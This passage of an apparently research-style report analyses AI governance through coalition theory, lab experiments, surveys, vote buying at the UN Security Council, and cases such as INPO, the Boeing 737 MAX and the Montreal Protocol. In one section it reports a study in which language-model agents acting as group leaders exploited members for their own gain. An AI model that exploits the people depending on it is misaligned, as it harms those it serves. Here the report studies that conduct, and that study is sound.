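This is a problem for proposals in which a few states pay for AI safety research that everyone can use. More members would add little to a best-shot good, but the founders might still demand that other states join for the sake of fairness. Governments may care less about fairness than volunteers do, although their voters may object to paying for others.

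### Leaders who need few or many supporters

*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch, 2015) reports the most direct laboratory test of the winning-coalition model. Leaders in the experiment played a game against other groups, divided the winnings within their own group and then stood for re-selection. Some needed a large winning coalition to keep their position, and others needed a small one.

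Leaders with large coalitions relied heavily on public goods when they distributed the winnings, while those with small coalitions were more likely to give private benefits. Supporters of a small-coalition leader also received more private benefits in later rounds than non-supporters, while supporters of a large-coalition leader gained no such advantage. The theory predicts this loyalty effect. Small-coalition leaders also increased their own earnings over time, which Bausch interprets as a sign that they narrowed their coalitions after consolidating power.

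Larger coalitions received more of their winnings as public goods. This supports the theory's account of how leaders respond to incentives, but the rules of the game set those incentives, so the experiment can't show, for example, whether access to an AI model loses value when more supporters receive it. The public goods also benefited only the leader's group. Similarly, the leader of a group of a few chip-producing states could provide public goods to every member without benefiting the rest of the world.

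The choice of leader can matter in practice, although the winning-coalition model assumes that all leaders want the same things. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect someone to decide what the members would contribute. An elected leader could have free-ridden or favoured a majority. Delegation still led to full provision of the public good, mainly because groups elected public-spirited leaders and replaced those who did not bring about full contributions.

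In some cases, however, a bare majority exploited the contributions of everyone else. In a broad AI body that decides by simple majority, the majority might likewise agree to make the minority pay for safety.

### Language models as leaders and members

Researchers can also run such games with AI systems as the players. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents based on the language model GPT-6 Luna. An agent could lose 1 from its payoff each round alone or share that loss with others in a group. Joining meant handing control to the group's leader, which reduced a member's payoff by 0.6 per round. The leader could also exploit any member by taking a further 0.4 per round. Members could not leave for five rounds, after which any exploited member had to leave. The leader could then recruit replacements.

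Sharing the cost makes up for the loss of control only in groups of at least three members. The researchers calculate that the threat of losing a member can restrain a leader in groups of up to seven. If one of seven members leaves, the leader's own share of the cost rises from 1/7 to 1/6, or by 0.024 per round. With a 99% chance that each round leads to another, the leader's expected loss is about 2.3 if nobody fills the place. Exploiting the member for five rounds gains the leader about 2.0, so it isn't worthwhile. In a group of eight, the expected loss is only about 1.7, so exploitation is worthwhile.

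In the simulations, groups grew to as many as 14 members, broke up and formed again. Half of the simulations started with one agent in charge of all 30. In those simulations, after the first five rounds, leaders exploited an average of 53% of their members per round and took 104% of the total gain from sharing costs, so the members as a whole would have done better alone. When all the agents started independently, leaders exploited 42% of their members and took 92% of the gain.

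Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same information Luna had received at each decision and recorded its choices.

| Decision | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers to lead | 97% | 99% |
| Begins exploiting a further member, group of 3 to 7 | 21% | 31% |
| Begins exploiting a further member, group of 8 or more | 28% | 44% |
| Begins exploiting a further member, all groups | 32% | 42% |

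Both models exploited more often in groups of eight or more than in groups of three to seven. But Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either range, so it must have exploited most often in groups of two.

These results seem to contradict Bausch's, where larger coalitions did better, but the leaders in the simulations did not need anyone's vote. Their groups had many members and, in effect, no winning coalition, and a departing member was easy to replace. A private certifier with many clients could be in a similar position. It could neglect one client's interests if others were waiting to sign up, and the freedom to leave would protect a client only if the certifier could not easily replace its fees. The game also involves a shared cost that doesn't benefit outsiders, so it doesn't test whether anyone would supply a public good.

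Artificial players cost little to run, and researchers can put two of them in exactly the same situation, which they can't do with two heads of government. Their behaviour is direct evidence about AI agents that companies might use to negotiate or manage on their behalf, but much weaker evidence about people. Luna and Sol differed on whether to exploit in 34% of identical situations, so the choice of model can change the result considerably. Their written explanations also differed, though these don't establish what caused their choices. When only Sol exploited, Sol mostly wrote that new members would replace those who left, while Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs after members left.

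The number of simulations is also small. Agents in the same simulation affect one another, so their thousands of decisions aren't independent observations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore describe the differences without claiming that they are statistically significant.

### A race between pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants act as companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

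Each round also paid a small amount. If both players chose Safe, each received 1, and if both chose Unsafe, each received 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player received 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

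The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do better if both are always safe. But one unsafe choice is enough to beat a safe rival, and even when the maximum risk is 90%, that choice adds only a 10% chance of a setback. Players therefore have a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than their rival in all three versions.

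Before collecting the data, the researchers preregistered their hypotheses that a maximum risk of 90% would produce more safe choices than 60%, and that participants' general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The main regressions cover 338 participants and their decisions from the second round on. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

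The rate was 64% at a maximum risk of 10%, but the researchers added this version after seeing the first results. South Africans also made up 69% of its participants, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant differences among the three levels of risk.

They then looked for other patterns and found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe response by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

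However, the effect of the opponent's choice is smaller and narrowly misses statistical significance in the preregistered type of regression, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to risk than others. Part of the larger estimate may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one of the two fullest regressions, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third when both players had just played Safe. In the other, which leaves out the first-round choice, the effect was not significant. Among participants who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice were slightly lower for those further behind. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these analyses were exploratory and don't establish that one player's choice caused the next.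 An experiment could test for such a causal effect by assigning some players a rival that always plays Unsafe.

The risk in this race was also private, because a player whose rival won faced no setback, however unsafe the rival had been. Safe play protected only the player who chose it, though it also gave the rival a better chance of the prize. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people supply safety as a public good, or whether a shared hazard makes them more careful. A version in which the winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings could test that. Testing whether fewer developers make a race safer, as several of the models predict, would also require races with more than two players.

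### Does the public want safety?

In the winning-coalition model, a is the weight that coalition members give to safety. A leader who needs 97 supporters spends 90% on safety when a is 0.3, but only 49% when a is 0.1. Surveys can give some idea of whether voters would push for safety, but they can't provide a value for a.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint survey experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features the researchers vary at random. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology companies would write the rules, which would apply nationally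 or internationally.

The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would choose a proposal. A minus sign means they preferred the alternative, and "ns" means the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
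| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (ns) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (ns) | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (ns) | 1.6 (ns) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (ns) | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

These figures understate how often respondents chose safety over a different aim, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time overall, and about 69% of the time in the two European countries, 65% in the United States and 51% in China.

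Chinese respondents agreed more strongly than people in any other surveyed country that AI needs regulation, with an average of 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they were almost evenly divided between safety and innovation as its aim, and preferred national rules written by the government. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. People living under an authoritarian government may also hesitate to say they prefer company or international rules to the government's, so the Chinese answers on those points warrant some caution.

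A body that represented the British, German and American publics would therefore have good reason to favour safety over innovation. Adding China would weaken the case for safety if its delegates followed public opinion, but including it might still be necessary if it has developers capable of causing a catastrophe. Respondents who saw AI as riskier or less predictable had a stronger preference for safety, so a serious accident might increase public support for it.

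Selectorate theory predicts that outsiders will want a larger deciding group than insiders do. The answers on international rules fit this fairly well. Support for such rules was strongest in South Africa, India and Brazil, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents opposed them. However, respondents did not choose who would vote in an international body, so they may have wanted common rules without wanting every state to have an equal say. Support was greater for international rules on AI in warfare, at 5.0 points, than in the workplace or policing, at about 2 points each, perhaps because people see more need for such rules when the harm crosses borders.

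None of the questions concerned frontier AI or a global catastrophe. In the workplace, "safety" could mean protection from losing a job, and in policing it could mean protection from biased surveillance. Respondents also didn't have to give up anything of their own. The weight a in the model measures how people compare safety with private benefits, but these respondents compared two aims that could both benefit the public. A voter might prefer safety to innovation and still accept a looser rule in return for a local data centre and the jobs it brought.

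The people who run AI governance arrangements may also value safety less than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 respondents who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker, a large difference given that the average preference was 12.5 points. Its preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and few of these respondents are likely to be diplomats or regulators. But if officials share the views of people with similar education and incomes, they could give safety less weight than the public would, even when nobody lobbies them.

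## Statistics on coalition size and public goods

In Bausch's laboratory experiment, leaders who needed more supporters provided more public goods. To test whether this holds for real governments, researchers need to know how many supporters each leader depends on, but no government publishes that number. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors estimated it from existing datasets on political systems.

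### How the book measured coalitions

*Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) describes how W and S are scored. W, the size of the winning coalition, runs from 0 to 1. A country gets a quarter of a point for each of four features: a civilian government, a leader who neither inherited power nor won a rigged election, a top office open to outsiders, and competing parties. S, the size of the selectorate, is 0 if there is no legislature, 0.5 if there is an appointed one, and 1 if there is an elected one.

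The book acknowledges that these scores are crude. A democracy of 300,000 people and one of 300 million can both have a W of 1. A civilian government without a legislature gets a W of at least 0.25 and an S of 0, even though the winning coalition is by definition part of the selectorate. Bormann and colleagues found that W exceeded S in 1,513 of 12,459 cases, or 12%.

The book compares these scores with many outcomes. It treats civil liberties, political rights, transparency and peace as core public goods that people everywhere want. It also examines health, education, social security and trade, and uses black markets, construction spending and corruption as signs of private benefits.

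Most of the reported associations were large. In one illustration, two countries start with an income of $2,000 per person. After a century, income per person is $23,627 in the country with a large coalition and still $2,000 in the one with a small coalition.

Clarke and Stone re-estimated the book's results in a 2006 draft of their critique. The table gives the change associated with moving from the smallest coalition to the largest. Each observation is one country in one year, and "ns" again means not statistically significant.

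| Outcome | Observations | Book's estimate | Clarke and Stone's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political rights, on a seven-point scale | 3,223 | +5.9 | +1.2 |
| Life expectancy, in years | 2,042 | +13.5 | +2.7 |
| Adult illiteracy, in percentage points | 2,709 | −36 | −13 |
| Economic growth, in percentage points a year | 2,312 | +1.7 | −0.5 (ns) |
| Government spending, as a percentage of GDP | 2,373 | +2.3 | −4.5 |

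### Coalition size or democracy?

The two sets of estimates differ because large coalitions and democracy usually go together, with a correlation of about 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match). Democracies might provide more public goods for reasons unrelated to coalition size, such as a free press, so the book tried to control for democracy. It first predicted each country's democracy score from W and S, then added only the part of the score they didn't explain, called the residual, to the main analysis.

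To see what goes wrong, suppose 20 countries have public goods scores that depend only on whether they are democracies. Every democracy scores 10 and every other country scores 0.

| | Democracies | Other countries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large coalition | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Small coalition | 1 | 9 | 1 |

Coalition size has no effect here, since democracies score 10 and non-democracies score 0 whether the coalition is large or small. An analyst who ignored democracy would compare the average scores for large and small coalitions and conclude that a large coalition adds 8 points.

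The residual method gives the same wrong answer. Coalition size predicts a 90% chance of democracy in the first row and a 10% chance in the second. The residuals left after subtracting these predictions are uncorrelated with coalition size, so the method attributes the whole 8-point gap between the rows to coalition size. If the analyst uses the democracy score instead of the residuals, the estimated effect of coalition size falls to 0.

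Clarke and Stone proved that the book's method is equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis. When they re-estimated 70 of the book's results with the actual variables included, 28 were no longer significant and 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70.

The results for core public goods and economic growth weakened most. Many others still held but were weaker, including those for three of the four education measures and seven of the ten health measures. A few, such as those for trade and measles immunity, became stronger.

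Clarke and Stone also replaced W/S with the share of the electorate that had voted for the governing parties in 20 democracies. Only 2 results supported the theory, while 10 contradicted it and 17 were not significant. These results are weaker evidence against the theory than they appear, because the test leaves out dictatorships, which have the smallest coalitions, and because the people who voted for a government may outnumber those it needs to stay in power.

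In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of residuals but defended the theory with new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy not already included in W. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it also explained more of the variation than those other elements did.

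The disagreement is therefore partly about how to define democracy. Competitive selection of leaders counts towards W, but it is also a large part of what most people mean by democracy, so statistics can't fully determine whether to attribute its effects to W or to democracy.

A treaty can give 193 states a vote on the director-general of an AI body, but it can't easily supply the free press, courts and opposition parties that a democratic government has to face. If these institutions are the main reason democracies provide more public goods, a broad vote will add less safety than the winning-coalition model predicts.

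### Better measures of coalition size

Bormann and colleagues measured coalitions through ethnic groups. In their version, W is the population share of the groups represented in the government, and S is the population share of all groups that don't suffer political discrimination. For example, a country might have three groups that make up 50%, 30% and 20% of its population. If the first governs alone and only the third suffers discrimination, W is 0.5 and S is 0.8. W can take any value up to S, which removes the impossible cases. But the measure works only where ethnicity shapes politics, and it counts everyone in a governing group as a supporter.

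Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built another measure of coalition size from the V-Dem project's data on political systems. They tested how well it and eight common indicators of regime type fitted 30 measures of what governments provide. The new measure generally fitted better, both among democracies and among other countries. That makes it harder to dismiss coalition size as another name for democracy. But both researchers helped create the theory, and a better fit doesn't establish that a larger coalition causes a government to provide more.

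Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita conclude in *Political Life Cycles* that leaders who have been in power longer provide fewer public goods than newer leaders with coalitions of the same size. Limiting the director's term, in addition to enlarging the coalition, might therefore help an AI body provide safety. A V-Dem policy brief reports that the diversity of a regime's supporters matters for how long the regime survives, which is a separate question from what it provides.

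### Aid to members of the Security Council

These studies compare national governments. Research on the United Nations Security Council gives more direct evidence about an international body and about payments its members receive from outside the body's budget.

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Five are permanent and can veto resolutions. The other ten serve two-year terms and cannot be re-elected immediately. A resolution needs nine votes, so even if all five permanent members agree, they need votes from four other members.

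In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) examined whether developing countries received more aid while they held a temporary seat. Their US aid data cover 1946 to 2001 and contain 5,425 country-year observations. Their UN aid data begin in 1960 and contain 4,041 observations. They compared each country with itself over time and accounted for worldwide changes in aid from year to year.

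US aid rose by an estimated 59% when a country joined the UN Security Council, and UN development aid rose by 8%. The US estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the UN estimate isn't significant. A typical developing country could expect about $16 million extra from the United States and $1 million from the UN, according to a news story reposted by Global Policy Forum.

The evidence is stronger for years when the council mattered most. Kuziemko and Werker ranked years by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned the council. Members received nearly 170% more US aid and 53% more UN aid than usual in the third of years with the most articles, but essentially nothing extra in the third with the fewest. A government campaigning for a seat years in advance could hardly have known how much coverage the council would get during its term.

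The timing also points to vote buying. US aid rose in the year of the election, peaked in the second year of the term and then fell to roughly its old level. If a seat had merely drawn attention to a country's poverty, or if the country was already gaining influence, aid should have stayed high. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, where the United States has long had great influence.

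When Kuziemko and Werker controlled for income per person, the sample shrank by more than a quarter and the increase in US aid in busy years fell to about 110%, significant only at the 10% level. They also measured aid, not votes, so they can't tell whether the money changed any decision. Some of it may have rewarded governments that would have voted the same way without it. Threats can work too. Yemen lost US aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq.

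Temporary members may be worth paying even though they have little voting power, because a government that wants a resolution has to find nine votes and may also value a wider majority for the sake of appearances. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation based on the voting rules that gives each permanent member 19.6% of the power and each temporary member less than 0.2%.

### What the money did to the recipients

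In 2010, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith reported that countries elected to the UN Security Council later grew more slowly and became less democratic than comparable countries without a seat. One explanation, from selectorate theory, is that aid lets a leader reward a small coalition without relying on a productive population. Their earlier paper, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, found that governments with this kind of independent income were more likely to respond to the threat of revolution by cutting public goods and becoming more authoritarian.

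It is difficult to show that the seat caused the harm. Members are not a random sample, since regional groups nominate candidates and two-thirds of the General Assembly must approve them. If countries tend to win seats when their economies are doing unusually well, their growth would probably slow afterwards anyway. The sums are also small. In a $10 billion economy, $16 million is 0.16% of a year's output, so a large effect on growth would have to come through politics, for example if the money helped a leader avoid reform. Vreeland and Dreher leave open whether the aid helps, harms or makes little difference.

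If the harm is real, buying votes in an AI body could also make the governments that sold them less answerable to their own people.

### When an AI body's votes are for sale

Suppose an AI council used the Security Council's voting rule to decide whether a developer could release a dangerous model. If the permanent members agreed, the release would need four more votes. At $16 million each, those votes would cost $64 million a year, which a state whose leading developer stood to gain $5 billion could easily pay. The true price might be much higher, because the $16 million is an average that includes quiet years and members who may have sold nothing.

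The Security Council evidence suggests that the pressure would be greatest when a decision mattered most. An AI body might therefore work honestly for years on reporting formats and testing methods, and still fail when it had to stop a valuable model. Outsiders could learn little from its routine work about how it would handle such a decision.

Buying a majority would cost more in a larger council. At $16 million each, 97 votes would cost about $1.6 billion. But buyers could look for cheaper votes from governments that depend on the support of few people at home. They could also pay through another organisation, as the United States apparently did through UNICEF, so a ban on gifts within the AI body would not be enough. Payment in the form of access to chips or models would be especially hard to police, because a state can describe it as ordinary trade.

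Secret ballots would make bought votes harder to verify. But they would also prevent citizens from learning how their own government voted, which would weaken a link the winning-coalition model relies on. Basing decisions on published technical criteria might protect better against vote buying, since a delegate who ignored a failed safety test would have to explain why.

Payments could also improve safety. A state that feared a catastrophe might pay others to accept a stricter rule, much as an exclusive benefit can keep states in a treaty. But vote buying favours whoever will pay most, and in AI that may well be the party with a profitable model to protect.

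### What carries over to AI regulation

The cross-country data mostly describe how governments spend their budgets on goods such as schools and clinics, which mainly benefit their own citizens. An AI regulator, by contrast, often provides safety by stopping a company from earning money, and much of the benefit goes to foreigners. A large coalition might fund safety research but still oppose a slowdown that raised prices or eliminated jobs.

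Two of the book's outcomes come closer to AI safety measures. One is transparency, measured by whether a government reported tax and income figures to the World Bank. This resembles incident reporting, because an outside body learns something that a government might prefer to hide. Clarke and Stone found that the book's estimates were more than double what they should have been, but the association with coalition size remained.

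The other is peace, which resembles restraint on speed because governments provide it by holding back. In the book, larger coalitions were associated with less war. After Clarke and Stone's correction, they were associated with more war in all three versions tested, significantly so in one.

The data also can't show how much safety would improve if the winning coalition in the modeled AI body grew from 18 states to 97, because a country's W score of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any number of votes on a council.

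## Case histories from nuclear power, aviation and the ozone layer

Histories of older technologies record who could overrule whom and what a party lost by refusing to cooperate, details that statistics on countries leave out. Some of these histories involve arrangements much like those proposed for AI. The same four questions apply to each case: who decided, what private benefits they received, which safety measures they supplied, and what made the parties comply.

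### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry that meeting the government's requirements was not enough and that it should also police its own standards. Before the end of the year, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

INPO belongs to the companies it inspects. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO's 27 members included every company with authority to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. They elected a board of 14 utility executives and paid most of the $81.6 million budget. A team of 15 to 20 people, some from other utilities, examines each plant about every two years.

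The team grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO gives the grade to the utility's chief executive in private. It also reveals every plant's grade to the chief executives at a closed yearly conference, where the head of a plant graded 4 has to explain the result.

The public doesn't see the grades. INPO officials argued that publicity would make utilities defensive and less frank with inspectors, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. But secrecy also kept some safety warnings from the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, publishes its warnings about safety problems, but over two years it issued about 180 and dropped about 12 more because INPO had already alerted the industry. Roughly one warning in 16 was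 therefore a club good, available only to operators. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its warnings regardless of what INPO had sent out.

INPO has no legal power over its members, but insurance gives them a strong reason to follow its recommendations. Utilities insure their plants against damage through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer reads INPO's reports and charges lower premiums to plants with the best grades. INPO can also suspend a member, which would make insurance hard to get, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

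Government power matters too, because peer pressure is not always enough to close a plant with serious problems. From late 1984, INPO's inspectors reported such problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some operators slept on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it to shut in 1987. An INPO panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and this pressure helped to force out several top executives.

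The winning-coalition model would predict a more lenient inspector than INPO. INPO's president needs the support of 8 of the 14 directors, who all come from companies that INPO inspects. With *a* at 0.3, the formula gives safety 42% of spending. If a shared hazard raised *a* to 1, safety would get 89%. The utilities shared such a hazard, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, for example, stalled an expected revival of nuclear power in the United States and led Germany to close its reactors.

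Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, gives a more financial explanation. Under the Price-Anderson Act, all operators share the cost of a large accident at any one plant, up to about $158 million per reactor today, or about $15 billion across 95 reactors. But in 1979 the limit was only $5 million per reactor, so the utilities probably worried more about losing public support than about the cost.

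The results look good. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant produced over 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Radiation exposure and industrial accident rates had fallen by a factor of seven. However, these are INPO's own figures, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Neither prevented a near-miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor vessel's lid.

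Much of this safety also saved plants money. An INPO executive interviewed in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a plant with six shutdowns a year would lose $60 million. INPO is therefore good evidence that a small group can supply safety when it is profitable, but weaker evidence that the group would show restraint when doing so loses money.

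A failure in the same industry supports this reading. Electric utilities also wrote a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash, and the federal government refrained from regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam at a Tennessee Valley Authority power station failed and released more than a billion gallons of it. The Authority also runs nuclear plants and belongs to INPO, but an ash spill did not threaten any other company's licence, and no strict regulator oversaw ash storage.

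New companies may now weaken INPO, because a start-up with no working reactors has less to lose than an established utility if an accident discredits the industry. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Of the other eight, one hopes to join soon and another says it is too early to commit.

The NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also cut back in 1982, reducing one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. It gave 90 of the 95 US reactors its top rating for 2025, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Those reactors were overseen by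 both the NRC and INPO, so their ratings don't show how a newcomer would perform with less oversight from each.

### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new aircraft is safe to fly, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. Delegation saves public money, and these employees know the design better than government staff do, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers.

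The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people.

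Boeing had much to gain from a quick and undemanding certification. It was competing with Airbus for orders, and airlines wanted an aircraft their pilots could fly without costly simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Congressional investigators concluded, in preliminary findings quoted by Good Morning America, that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped it avoid closer scrutiny and more pilot training.

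The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the fatal crashes on Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. A later committee statement (2020) cites a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management. Some engineers and test pilots raised concerns about MCAS, but CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that Boeing never fixed the problems.

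Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* describes a separate review that found the certification process effective, and the committee's leading Republican welcomed it. Delegation had coincided with an excellent safety record for many years, so it isn't always dangerous. But both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had met the rules, which makes it hard to blame the crashes only on rule-breaking. A company that decides which parts of its product are new or critical also influences where the regulator looks. An AI developer would have the same influence if it chose which of its model's abilities to report as dangerous.

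INPO also relies on industry experts, but many of them come from other utilities, which would suffer from an accident and gain nothing from a lenient grade. Boeing's representatives checked a product that their own employer wanted to sell. INPO's inspections also supplement the government's, whereas Boeing's employees did part of the government's work.

The case fits poorly with the theory that a valuable licence makes its holder careful. Regulators grounded the MAX for about 20 months, which cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the company had a strong financial reason to avoid a crash. But its managers apparently didn't believe a crash was likely, and a large penalty only makes people guard against dangers they recognise.

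### The ozone treaty

In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. They have eliminated nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it bans, and scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level in about 2066.

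Barrett's theory predicts that a demanding treaty will attract few members, but some countries had reason to make the Montreal Protocol's cuts even if nobody else did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that making the cuts alone would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Olson calls a group privileged when at least one member has reason to provide a public good alone. The world was such a group, and the treaty had to bring in the countries with less to gain.

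Trade limits gave those countries a reason to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members and later stopped exporting to them. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would lose both suppliers and customers, and its loss would grow as more countries joined. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. The treaty could take effect only after 11 countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

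Poorer countries objected that rich ones had caused most of the damage. The treaty gave them ten extra years to meet its limits, and in 1990 the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay the added cost of switching to substitutes. China and India joined soon afterwards. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision requires a majority in each group. Donors therefore can't direct the money to countries they favor on their own, as the United States apparently did with aid to members of the Security Council.

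Chemical companies also benefited privately. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had cut back its research into substitutes around 1980 because customers had no reason to pay more for them. A worldwide limit would create a market for substitutes, which few competitors could make. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. Historians disagree about how much the prospect of profit influenced the company, which also faced growing scientific evidence and the threat of stricter rules that applied only in the United States. Some substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

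Atmospheric monitoring helped to check compliance. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although no country had declared any new production. Measurements in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again within a few years.

AI lacks several of these advantages. A secret training run leaves no trace in the air. Computing power also has many legitimate uses, so a ban on trading it would cost members far more than a ban on CFCs. A developer can replace a risky model with a safer one that does the same work, much as DuPont replaced one coolant with another, but a developer that slows down has no substitute to sell. The ozone treaty is therefore a better guide to spreading existing safety techniques than to slowing development.

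### One nuclear agency with two tasks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has about 180 member states. It checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, and it helps them run reactors safely. It spends roughly four times as much of its regular budget on inspections as on safety and security, and its powers are weighted even more heavily towards inspections. The winning-coalition model would predict equal effort on both tasks, because the same 35-member Board of Governors oversees them.

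The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspectors measure nuclear material, compare it with the state's records, and leave cameras and seals between visits. If the numbers don't match or a state blocks access, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board has reported North Korea and Iran, among others.

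Even the IAEA's powers have limits. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited only the sites it had declared. In 1997, states agreed on stronger inspection rules, though each can choose whether to adopt them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The IAEA can report violations, but it depends on powerful states to respond.

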